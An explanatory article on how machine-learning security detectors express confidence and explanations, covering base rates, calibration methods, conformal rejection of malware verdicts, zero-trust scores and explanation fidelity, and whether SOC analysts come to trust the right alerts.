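# Trust scores and explanations in AI security systems: how they are combined and whether people trust the right alerts

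## What are trust, confidence and explanation in an AI security system?

Many computer security tools use machine learning to assess whether a network connection, file, software flaw or email is dangerous. Along with its verdict, such a tool may show a number for how much to trust the verdict and an explanation of how the model reached it, both meant to help the person who has to act. Researchers in machine learning, security and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have investigated whether these aids help that person accept correct verdicts and reject wrong ones.

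A detector might flag a network connection as part of a port scan, in which an attacker tries one entry point after another to see which respond. The screen shows "87%" and three features: many connections from the same address, very short connections, and few successful logins. An analyst must either escalate the alert (pass it on for investigation) or close it.

The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives, sorts and investigates an organisation's security alerts. Triage is deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour: tier-1 analysts do the triage, tier-2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier-3 analysts hunt for threats and do forensic work.

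The 87% is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its verdict being correct. Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is right, so that about 87 of every 100 verdicts given at 87% confidence are correct. Calibration is not guaranteed, and an analyst cannot tell from the figure alone whether a model has it.

The detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive classifies a harmless event as an attack, such as when the organisation's own inventory software counts machines and is mistaken for an attacker scanning the network. A false negative classifies an attack as harmless, and usually no alert appears. A false positive wastes an analyst's time, whereas a false negative can lead to a breach. IBM put the average cost of a breach at $4.88 million in 2024, a figure cited by Ndichu and colleagues. Because the consequences differ so much, *Decision-Aware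 Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) treats triage as a cost-sensitive decision, in which the confidence needed to escalate an alert depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Escalating every alert would not solve the problem, because investigating false alarms leaves analysts less time for real attacks.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that 1 event in 1,000 is an attack. A detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events, which sounds excellent. Out of 100,000 events, 100 are attacks and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless events. The queue now holds 1,098 alerts, of which 99 are real, or about 9%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in general form:

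P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) ÷ [P(attack) × P(alarm | attack) + P(harmless) × P(alarm | harmless)]

Detecting more attacks barely changes the share of alerts that are real. Even if the detector caught every attack, that share would be only about 9%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result without considering how rarely the thing being tested for occurs. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector catches all of these traces and raises false alarms on 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it raises false alarms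 on 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate, so the paper draws on research on power stations, mills and ships. That research seemed to indicate that most operators have lost faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a paper on how security teams narrow their detection rules, describes later work on noisy alert streams as a response to Axelsson's result.

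Real alert queues look at least as bad. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 115 million network alerts from four years at the SOC of a supercomputing centre in Illinois. The SOC team had nine members, and its monitoring tool produced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of the alerts related to successful attacks, and at least 27% came from failed attempts. Another 49% were what practitioners call benign triggers, where the rule matched correctly but the activity had a legitimate business reason. Network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. This is one SOC with an unusually open research network, so the exact percentages will not apply to a bank.

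Benign triggers complicate the phrase "false positive". In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then studied 21 in more depth. The practitioners confirmed that their tools raise many false alarms, but attributed most of them to benign triggers. In the port-scan example, the detector would correctly identify a scan but wrongly classify it as an attack. An 87% score for "this is a scan" would deserve a very different response from an 87% score for "this is an attack". The analyst also often has local knowledge that the model lacks. For example, the analyst may know that the inventory software runs on Tuesdays.

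The meaning of a published test score also depends on the base rate. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that investigate security incidents, one agent missed 14 of 475 real attacks and flagged 85 of 319 harmless cases. About 84% of its alarms were correct on that test set, where 60% of the cases were attacks. If the agent had the same error rates on a queue where 1 case in 1,000 is an attack, only roughly 0.4% of its alarms would be correct, so they would deserve far less trust.

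### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to act on an AI verdict without checking it fully. Trustworthiness is how much the verdict, or the system behind it, deserves to be acted on, regardless of whether anyone trusts it. Reliance is whether the person accepts or rejects the verdict.

Researchers define trust differently. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines it as the attitude that an agent, human or automatic, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Others, including Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to the sense used here. The choice of definition matters less than separating trust from behaviour, which Lee and See do because workload, time and self-confidence also affect what people do.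 An analyst who distrusts the detector may still accept its verdict because forty alerts are waiting, while one who trusts it may recheck every verdict because a manager insists. A trust questionnaire therefore does not measure whether people rely on the system, and an acceptance rate is at best indirect evidence of trust.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who relied on a faulty automatic navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground, and paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost their benefits. In security, over-reliance means accepting a wrong verdict and under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, and either can let an attacker through.

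| AI verdict | Truth | Analyst accepts | Analyst rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Attack | Investigation starts | Under-reliance: attack goes on |
| Attack | Harmless | Over-reliance: wasted work | Alert rightly closed |
| Harmless | Harmless | Event rightly ignored | Under-reliance: wasted work |
| Harmless | Attack | Over-reliance: attack goes on | Attack caught |

The goal is therefore calibrated trust, meaning that a person's trust is high where the AI tends to be right and low where it tends to be wrong. This differs from calibrated confidence, which is a property of the model's numbers. Trust can match the AI's average accuracy and still not be calibrated in this sense. Suppose a detector is right on 90% of its malware alerts and 10% of its port-scan alerts, with equal numbers of each. An analyst who gives every alert a 50% chance of being right matches the detector's overall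 record but can't tell which alerts to believe. The analyst's trust lacks what Lee and See call resolution, meaning that trust varies with the system's capability, and specificity, meaning that trust attaches to particular functions and moments rather than the system as a whole. Specificity has practical value. The agent in *SIR-Bench* correctly dismissed 83% of harmless misconfiguration cases but only 61% of harmless cases involving brute-force attacks (repeated password guessing), so an analyst has reason to check its brute-force alarms more carefully.

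Calibration alone does not explain why someone trusts a system. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse or better, and measuring trust again. If trust does not change, it was unwarranted. In their example, companies with large budgets tend to build both good models and polished interfaces, so a user who trusts a system because of its interface will often be right, but would keep trusting it if someone swapped in a bad model. Similarly, an analyst who believes every alert because the vendor is respected is well calibrated only until an update breaks the detector.

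Jacovi and colleagues add that trust always concerns a particular behaviour, which they call a contract and think should be stated openly. An analyst may trust the detector to notice scans but not to tell hostile scans from routine ones. They also argue that trust requires risk. If the person loses nothing when the AI is wrong, or already knows the answer, asking "do you trust it?" measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. This is a serious objection to laboratory studies that use trivial tasks.

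On Jacovi and colleagues' account, explanations should increase distrust where the model does not deserve trust, as well as increasing trust, which is the purpose people often give them. They imagine a classifier that is right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals which kinds of case it gets right, the user can act on those verdicts and ignore the rest, which makes the model more useful though no more accurate.

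### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automatic recommendation over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) divide the resulting errors into commission and omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation without checking it, as when an analyst cuts a healthy server off the network because the detector flagged it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning, as when an analyst never looks at a compromised server because the detector did not flag it. Explanations cannot help in the second case because there is no alert to explain.

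*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an ethics article, distinguishes two ways people follow a machine against the evidence. In the weak form, the user never consults contrary evidence that is easily available. In the strong form, the user knows of the evidence and follows the system anyway. A SOC analyst shows the weak form by not opening the log, and the strong form by reading in the log that the connection came from the inventory software and still escalating the alert. A remedy for one form may do little for the other. Putting the log entry on the same screen might cure the weak form, but an analyst with the strong form has already read it.

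Whether people correct an AI's mistakes seems to depend a good deal on the effort required. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting took extra work, and also when they already thought well of AI. This was not a security task, but analysts triaging alerts under time pressure face the same temptation to skip the extra work.

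Accepting a wrong verdict is not always a sign of bias, however. If a certain type of verdict is right 95 times in 100 and checking one takes an hour, accepting them all may be sensible even though 5 in 100 will be wrong, depending on how much harm a mistake would do. Analysts can also trust a system too little. Ndichu and colleagues warn that opaque AI decisions invite under-trust as well as over-trust, and analysts have good reason to become distrustful when only 9% of the alerts in their queue are genuine.

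### The explanations that analysts see

The most common explanation in security tools is feature attribution, which gives each input feature a share of the verdict. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) give the example of a port scan, where an analyst has reason to trust the model if it picks out many short connections with few successful logins, because that is what a port scan looks like. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), one of the two dominant methods, makes many slightly altered copies of the flagged connection and records the detector's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The model's coefficients become the features' scores. LIME assumes that the features are independent of one another, which is seldom true of network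 data.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings according to what each player adds. Suppose the detector's average output is 10%. Knowing only the number of connections raises it to 50%, knowing only their duration raises it to 20%, and knowing both raises it to 87%. The number of connections adds 40 points if it comes first and 67 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 53.5. Duration adds 10 or 37, so its share is 23.5. The shares sum to 77, the difference between 10% and 87%. With dozens of features there are far too many orderings to try, so SHAP estimates the shares. As Bhusal and colleagues describe it, SHAP also generates new samples and fits a linear model, but it weights each sample by the role its combination of features plays in the game-theoretic calculation, not by its closeness to the original. Both methods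 divide up the model's output without adding evidence about the network, and a false alarm comes with a list of features just as a true one does.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the verdict. For example, the detector would have classified the traffic as harmless if there had been 12 connections from this address instead of 400. Counterfactual methods search for the nearest example that the model classifies the other way and present the difference. Ndichu and colleagues think counterfactuals suit SOC work particularly well because they point to something the analyst can investigate. In this example, the analyst could find out what normally makes 400 connections from that address. But which example is nearest depends on the model's boundary between attack and harmless traffic, so if that boundary is in the wrong place, the counterfactual will reproduce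 the mistake.

Language models now also write explanations in prose, either by turning another detector's feature scores into sentences or by giving reasons for their own verdicts. Ndichu and colleagues report on PAIEL, a system by Kaneko and colleagues that adds protocol details and context to the language model's prompt. Analysts judged its explanations of network events more accurate and more useful than the plain model's output. Ndichu and colleagues also describe a ten-month field study in which 45 SOC analysts sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The analysts used it mainly to understand things like unfamiliar commands and made high-stakes decisions themselves. Prose explanations are easy to read, but a language model can invent details, and it can write a fluent account of why a connection is hostile whether or not that account matches the computation behind the verdict.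 Fluency may then raise trust for a reason unrelated to whether the verdict is right, as the polished interface does in Jacovi and colleagues' example.

### Three things called a "trust score"

Researchers and vendors use "trust score" for numbers that measure different things. One kind, such as the 87% on the analyst's screen or a corrected version of it, rates the reliability of a single verdict. Another rates the quality of an explanation: its fidelity (how well it reflects what the model used), its stability (how little it changes when the input or random seed changes slightly) or its domain alignment (how closely the features it highlights match those an expert would consider relevant). A third kind comes from people, who give a rating from 1 to 7 after using the tool.

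The port-scan alert could have all of these at once, and they may not agree. Suppose the inventory software caused the scan again. The verdict is then wrong, although the model gave it 87%. The explanation can still get top marks, because the model did rely on the number and length of the connections, and an expert would have looked at the same features. The analyst may rate the tool 6 out of 7 because the list of features looks sensible.

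Much of the confusion in the literature comes from substituting one of these ratings for another. If a paper reports that adding SHAP raised the trust score from 0.6 to 0.8, the reader needs to know what the score measured. Displaying a SHAP chart cannot make an existing verdict more reliable. If the score measured explanation quality, the new explanations describe the model better than the old ones, including when the model is wrong. If it came from a questionnaire, people liked the tool more, which is good only if its verdicts are reliable enough to justify that.

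## How is the reliability of one detection turned into a number?

A classifier computes a score before it gives a verdict, and the percentage an analyst sees is usually that score converted to a number between 0 and 1. A random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees. A support vector machine draws a boundary between harmless and malicious examples and measures how far a new example lies from it. Logistic regression and neural networks compute a number called a logit, z, and convert it with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), so a logit of 0 becomes 50% and 1.9 becomes 87%. None of these conversions takes into account how often past alerts with the same score turned out to be attacks.

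### Why raw confidence is often too high

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared an older 5-layer network with a newer 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The newer one was right more often, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

Guo and colleagues attribute this overconfidence to how networks are trained. Training minimises a penalty, the negative log-likelihood, which for each example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can still reduce the penalty by raising p. Going from 90% to 99%, for example, cuts it from 0.105 to 0.010. Training therefore keeps raising confidence after the classifications have stopped changing,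 and the high confidence carries over to new examples, on which the network is less often right. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the penalty on the same images was getting worse. The problem was greater in larger networks, although Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim that size causes it.

Not all later networks have this fault. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that two newer designs, Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, are both highly accurate and well calibrated, according to the review of calibration research in *VOLTA* (2026). Random forests can be underconfident, because averaging many trees pulls scores away from 0 and 1. In security, unfamiliar input is the bigger worry. In *A Unified Framework for Trustworthy Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*, a 2026 research plan, Fawaz, Ayoub and Giordano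 warn that models often give highly certain verdicts on traffic unlike their training data, such as new attacks.

### Measuring the gap

A reliability diagram shows whether confidence is calibrated. The tester sorts verdicts into bins by confidence, works out what share of each bin was correct, and plots that share against the bin's average confidence. Points on the diagonal mean perfect calibration, and points below it mean overconfidence. Suppose a detector's last 1,000 verdicts look like this:

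| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 82% | 14 points |

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number by averaging the gaps, with each bin weighted by its share of the verdicts:

ECE = Σ (verdicts in bin ÷ all verdicts) × |share correct − average confidence|

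The weighted average gap here is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 12 + 0.5 × 14 = 11.6 percentage points. Guo and colleagues also describe maximum calibration error, the largest single gap (14 points here), for uses where the worst case matters most.

The weighting makes ECE a poor guide when attacks are rare. The detector in the base-rate example flags 1,098 of 100,000 events, and 99 of the flagged events are real attacks. Suppose it gives every flagged event an 87% chance of being an attack and every other event almost none. Only 9% of the alerts are real, so the 87% the analyst sees is 78 points too high. But alerts are 1.1% of all events, and almost all the others are harmless, as predicted. The ECE is therefore about 0.9 points, which would look excellent in a paper. An ECE computed over alerts alone would show the 78-point error.

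A useless score can also have a low ECE, such as a label of "9%" on every alert in a queue where 9% are real. Wide bins can make a model look better calibrated than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin. *VOLTA* cites a 2019 result that models corrected with common methods are less well calibrated than researchers had reported.

### Correcting the scores

The usual remedy is to adjust the detector's output without changing the detector, using past alerts that it was not trained on and that someone has confirmed as real threats or false alarms.

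Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces the raw probability with 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(az+b)), where z is the logit of the raw probability. A fitting program chooses the values of a and b that make the known outcomes most likely. If a = 0.5 and b = −1, a raw 87% has a logit of 1.9, which becomes −0.05, so the corrected probability is 49%. A raw 99% becomes 79%. A tool that labels anything above 50% an attack would therefore no longer label the first alert an attack. Temperature scaling, a simpler relative, divides the logits by a single number, so it never changes which answer has the highest probability. Guo and colleagues found it surprisingly effective on most of their datasets.

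Isotonic regression corrects raw scores using a step function that can rise or stay level as the raw score rises, but never fall. If 30% of past alerts scoring 60–70% were attacks, but only 20% of those scoring 70–80%, the method merges the two groups and, if they are the same size, gives both 25%. Because it doesn't assume a smooth curve, it can correct irregular distortions that Platt scaling cannot. With few labelled alerts, however, the steps can reflect chance.

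Both methods assume that future alerts will resemble the ones used for the correction. In security, a difference in the share of attacks can be enough to break that assumption. Suppose a calibrated score is 87% on a test set where 55% of the records are attacks. The score means the odds of an attack are about 6.7 to 1. They were already about 1.2 to 1 before the record was examined, so the evidence in the record multiplied them by about 5.5. On a network where 1 event in 1,000 is an attack, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same evidence raises them to about 1 to 182, a probability of roughly 0.5%. A SOC therefore learns very little from a vendor's benchmark calibration until it repeats the calibration on its own alerts.

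Another limit of calibration is that Platt scaling and isotonic regression preserve the order of the scores, apart from ties, however much local data is available. If the inventory software's scan scored higher than a real intrusion before calibration, it will not score lower afterwards. Calibration therefore doesn't help an analyst who works down a sorted list, even if it makes the percentages much more accurate.

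### Distance to known examples

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, tried to improve the ranking itself by ignoring the classifier's own score. Their method takes the training examples of each class and discards a fraction of outliers, the ones in the most sparsely populated regions. For a new example it then computes

trust score = distance to the nearest other class ÷ distance to the predicted class

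Suppose the detector calls a connection an attack. If the nearest known attack is 2 units away and the nearest known harmless connection is 6 units away, the score is 6 / 2 = 3, and the connection does look more like an attack. If the distances are 8 and 2, the score is 2 / 8 = 0.25, and the connection looks much more like harmless traffic. The score can be any number from zero upwards, so it is not a probability, and someone has to choose the score below which a verdict counts as unreliable.

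On five small benchmark datasets, with three kinds of classifier, this score identified correct and incorrect verdicts better than the classifier's own confidence did. The advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On three larger image datasets there was little or no improvement, and Jiang and colleagues call the result on a fourth essentially negative. Distances become less informative when each example has very many features, and they depend on how the features are represented. Both problems matter in security, where a malware detector may use thousands of features and a network record mixes bytes, seconds and counts. *Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) also judges a verdict by its neighbours, but combines them adaptively.

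Jiang and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high trust score means the classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best one possible given the features. This guarantee is narrower than the name "trust score" suggests, because even the best possible classifier can be wrong when the features don't distinguish hostile activity from harmless activity. The inventory software's scan has the same number and length of connections as the hostile scans around it, so it would get a high trust score and still be a false alarm.

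The ratio also doesn't measure how unfamiliar a connection is. A connection 1 unit from the attacks and 1.1 units from the harmless traffic scores 1.1. One that is 100 units from the attacks and 110 from the harmless traffic gets the same score, even though it resembles nothing the detector was trained on.

### Credibility and the rejection of doubtful malware verdicts

Malware researchers needed to measure how unusual a file is because attackers rewrite malware to evade detection. A classifier trained on last year's files therefore gradually loses accuracy, a problem known as concept drift. Transcend, which Jordaney and colleagues presented in 2017, rejects a verdict when the file differs too much from earlier files in the class the model assigned it to. The rejected file is quarantined for an expert or another tool to examine. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues,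 2020) reworked the method into a faster successor, Transcendent.

The method borrows its statistics from conformal prediction, a theory for attaching guarantees to predictions. It starts from a nonconformity measure, any number that is larger when an example fits its class less well. For a random forest this can be the share of trees that disagree with the verdict, and for a support vector machine it can be closeness to the boundary. The credibility of a verdict is then

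credibility = known examples of the predicted class that fit no better than the new one ÷ all known examples of that class

Suppose a detector classifies an app as malicious and compares it with 1,000 known malicious apps. If 30 of them fit the malicious class as badly as the new app or worse, the verdict's credibility is 0.03. If the rejection threshold is 0.10, the tool withholds the verdict because its credibility is too low. A search program uses past data to set a separate threshold for each class, typically to maximize accuracy on accepted verdicts without rejecting more than a fixed share.

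Drift shows up as an excess of low credibility values. Even if malware had not changed, roughly 10% of ordinary malicious apps would have a credibility below 0.10, because some members of any class are less typical than others. A credibility of 0.03 does not mean that the verdict has a 3% chance of being right. Conformal prediction's formal guarantee does not hold under drift, because it requires new examples to come from the same source as the old ones.

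Barbero and colleagues tested Transcendent on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018, training on the first year and testing month by month on the other four. They measured F1, which combines the share of malware alarms that are right with the share of malware caught, and runs from 0 to 1. The classifier averaged between 0.44 and 0.48 without rejection. Rejecting verdicts by credibility raised the average for the accepted ones to between 0.76 and 0.95, depending on the version of the method. Rejecting them by the classifier's ordinary probabilities gave averages of only 0.39 to 0.53. The tool set aside about 26 apps a day, and an average company can label an estimated 80. The original Transcend would have needed almost two years of processor time for this experiment, while the fastest new version took 11.5 hours.

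These results are strong but need qualifying. In two of the three versions, F1 on the rejected apps was zero, from which Barbero and colleagues conclude that every rejected verdict would have been wrong. However, F1 does not count harmless apps that were correctly cleared. A zero means that the tool rejected no correct malware alarms, but it may still have rejected any number of correct "harmless" verdicts.

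The comparison with ordinary probabilities also needs qualifying, because some of credibility's advantage may come from how the researchers set the cut-offs. Where nonconformity is just closeness to the classifier's boundary, credibility ranks the apps in each predicted class in the same order as the raw score does. A well-chosen cut-off on the raw score for each class could then reject the same apps, at least in the version that uses a single calibration set. The classifiers in the two arms also differed slightly before any rejection, at 0.440 and 0.405 in the fastest version. On PDF malware, where drift was mild, ordinary probabilities worked much better than on Android, though still less well than credibility.

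Researchers have extended this work since 2025. *DRMD* (2025) trains a malware detector by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties, and includes rejection among the detector's possible actions. Rejecting a file carries a penalty, and the paper tests three penalty levels. The detector can abstain as each file arrives, and the rejected files are then used for retraining. *FIRCE* (2026) applies conformal evaluation to intrusion response. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) looks for drift in the rules that classifiers learn, and notes that several existing methods need prompt and accurate labels, which often arrive late in malware work. This delay also affects calibration. Transcend and Transcendent remain the reference point for rejection in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for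 Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (November 2026).

### From a number to a decision

The costs of the two kinds of error determine how high a calibrated probability must be before an analyst should escalate. Let p be the probability that the event is an attack, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, and assume that correct decisions have zero cost.

- Escalating is a mistake if the event is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP.
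- Closing is a mistake if the event is an attack, so its expected cost is p × C_FN.

Escalating is at least as good when p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP. Moving the terms with p to one side gives p × (C_FP + C_FN) ≥ C_FP, so the threshold is

t* = C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, then t* = 1 ÷ 11 = 0.0909, and the analyst should escalate any event with at least a 9.1% chance of being an attack. The rule also applies to events the model calls harmless, because p is the chance of an attack, not the model's confidence in its verdict. An event that the model calls harmless with 87% confidence has a 13% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should escalate it.

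In the base-rate queue, 99 of the 1,098 alerts are real, or 9.02%, just under the threshold. Escalating them all would mean 999 needless investigations. Closing them all would miss 99 attacks, which at a ratio of 10 is equivalent to 990 needless investigations. Few SOCs would accept closing them all, which suggests that a ratio of 10 understates the harm of a missed attack. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold drops to about 0.001, and nearly every alert qualifies. The formula assumes that investigators always have time for one more case. When they don't, the order of the queue matters more than the threshold, and calibration doesn't improve that order.

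### A simulated test of cost-based triage

In *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, Chowdhury and Tanvir combined calibration with this threshold and simulated the effect on triage. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network records that UNSW Canberra generated in its laboratory by mixing normal activity with nine types of synthetic attack. They treated each record as one alert and trained a logistic regression, calibrated with Platt-style scaling, and a random forest, calibrated with isotonic regression.

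The paper compares three displays. The baseline shows only the verdict, and the simulated analyst escalates when the raw probability is at least 0.5. The "misaligned" display shows the raw probability, and the analyst escalates only when it is at least 0.7. The "aligned" display shows the calibrated probability, an uncertainty label and a recommendation to escalate if that probability is at least 0.0909. It also has a safety override that escalates any alert with a calibrated probability between 0.45 and 0.55. The penalty for errors is ten times the number of misses, plus the number of false alarms.

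| Classifier | Display | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Random forest | Aligned | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

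The aligned display cuts the cost by 83% for logistic regression and 93% for the random forest. The numbers do not support Chowdhury and Tanvir's conclusion that better trust signals can prevent many triage failures without any change to the detector.

No people took part, so the results don't show how people respond to a displayed percentage. Each "display" is a fixed rule that a program applied to the scores, and the 0.7 cut-off is a guess about how analysts react to raw confidence. The paper proposes a study with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners as future work.

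The displays differ in threshold as well as calibration. Lowering a threshold from 0.5 to 0.0909 will reduce misses and increase false alarms with almost any scores, calibrated or raw. To isolate the effect of calibration, the simulation would have needed a fourth condition that applied the 0.0909 threshold to the raw scores. Because both corrections preserve the order of the alerts, some threshold on the raw scores would reproduce the aligned results exactly. Calibration can help find that threshold, but the table does not show how much.

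For the random forest, the misaligned display produced a slightly lower weighted error total than the baseline. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 added 109 misses and removed 4,353 false alarms, a net reduction of 3,263 when each miss counts as ten false alarms. Misaligned confidence caused substantially more misses only for the logistic regression, though the paper describes the effect without that restriction.

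The safety override never changes a decision, because it covers alerts between 0.45 and 0.55, and the main rule already escalates everything above 0.0909. The override could matter only if the threshold exceeded 0.45, which happens only when a miss costs less than about 1.2 times as much as a false alarm. An uncertainty band would make sense around 0.0909 rather than around 0.5, which fits a different decision rule.

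The most important comparison is with a SOC that has no classifier and escalates everything. It misses nothing, and its cost equals the number of harmless records. UNSW lists 82,332 records in the official test file, and *Ensemble Classifier Design Tuned to Dataset Characteristics for Network Intrusion Detection* (2022) counts 37,000 of them as normal, so escalating everything would cost 37,000. Compared with that, the aligned logistic regression does worse, at 43,256, and the aligned random forest does better, at about half the cost.

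It is not certain which file Chowdhury and Tanvir tested on, because they say they followed the benchmark's own division but do not give the number of test records. Attacks make up 55.06% of the official test file, which matches the figure in *Benchmarking datasets for Anomaly-based Network Intrusion Detection* (2018), so labelling every record an attack would be 55% accurate. With 39,434 baseline errors, the random forest would be 52% accurate on that file, which is implausibly bad, and 78% accurate on the official training file, which has 175,341 records. If they tested on the training file, which has 56,000 normal records, escalating everything would have a total cost of 56,000 and both aligned classifiers would beat it, the logistic regression by 23%. On either file, a large part of the apparent gain comes from comparing the aligned rule with baselines that are several times worse than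 escalating everything.

The abundance of attacks in the data also favours a low threshold. The aligned random forest raised false alarms on 49% of harmless records if the test file was the smaller one, or 32% if it was the larger. Among 100,000 events with 100 attacks, those rates would produce about 32,000 to 49,000 false alarms, whereas closing every event would incur a penalty of 1,000 on the paper's own scale. A SOC would have to recalibrate the scores to its own base rate before using the threshold.

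### Trust scores for users and devices

Access-control systems use "trust score" in another sense, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207, 2020). Under zero trust, being inside the organisation's network does not by itself give anyone access to a resource, and the system evaluates each request individually. NIST calls the process that grants or refuses a request the trust algorithm. Its inputs include who is asking, the state of their device, the requirements of the resource and current threat intelligence. One variant checks a list of conditions that the request must meet. Another adds up the weighted inputs to get a score and compares it with a threshold for that resource. The algorithm may also take the user's recent behaviour into account.

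Such a score rates a user or device making a request, while confidence, the nearest-neighbour score and credibility all rate a verdict. A high trust score therefore gets a laptop access, whereas a high probability on an attack alert is a reason to cut the laptop off. Investigators can eventually establish which alerts were real attacks, and so check whether about 87% of the alerts given a probability of 87% were real. A device score of 70 out of 100 cannot be checked this way unless its designers specify what should happen to 70 in every 100 devices that receive it.

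The two kinds of score can still affect each other. If the detector wrongly flags the machine that runs the inventory software, an access-control system may lower that machine's score and block it before an analyst has looked at the alert. The lower device score may later look like independent evidence that the alert was right.

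## How is the quality of an explanation measured?

Investigators can check a detector's confidence against the alerts that proved to be real attacks, but nobody has a list of the detector's true reasons to check an explanation against, because it calculated its 87% confidence from dozens of features at once. Researchers instead measure an explanation's fidelity to the model, its stability, and its domain alignment, which is how well it matches expert judgement.

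### Fidelity

The two usual tests of fidelity alter the input and record how far the model's probability falls:

- Comprehensiveness = original probability − probability with the named features removed
- Sufficiency = original probability − probability with only the named features kept

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, because taking away the features the model relied on should lower its output, and low sufficiency, because those features alone should nearly reproduce the output. A detector usually needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it with an ordinary value, such as its average in harmless traffic.

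Suppose the port-scan detector reads 40 features and gives the alert 87%. If every feature had an ordinary value, it would give 10%. Three explanations of the alert might score as follows:

| Features in the explanation | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of connections, duration, successful logins | 12% | 0.75 | 80% | 0.07 |
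| Packet size, protocol, time of day | 86% | 0.01 | 11% | 0.76 |
| All 40 features | 10% | 0.77 | 87% | 0.00 |

The first explanation describes the model well, unlike the second. The third gets the best scores but is no use to an analyst, so methods can be compared fairly only if their explanations are the same length.

Comprehensiveness can also be too low when features duplicate each other. If the detector uses both the number of connections and the number per minute, removing the first might leave the probability at 85% because the second carries the same information. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, found a case of this in attack detection for Internet of Things devices, such as connected cameras. A feature called Number dominated the importance ranking of XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, but when Tolay retrained the model without it, F1 fell only from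 0.985597 to 0.985574. The original model may well have relied on Number, but other features could replace it.

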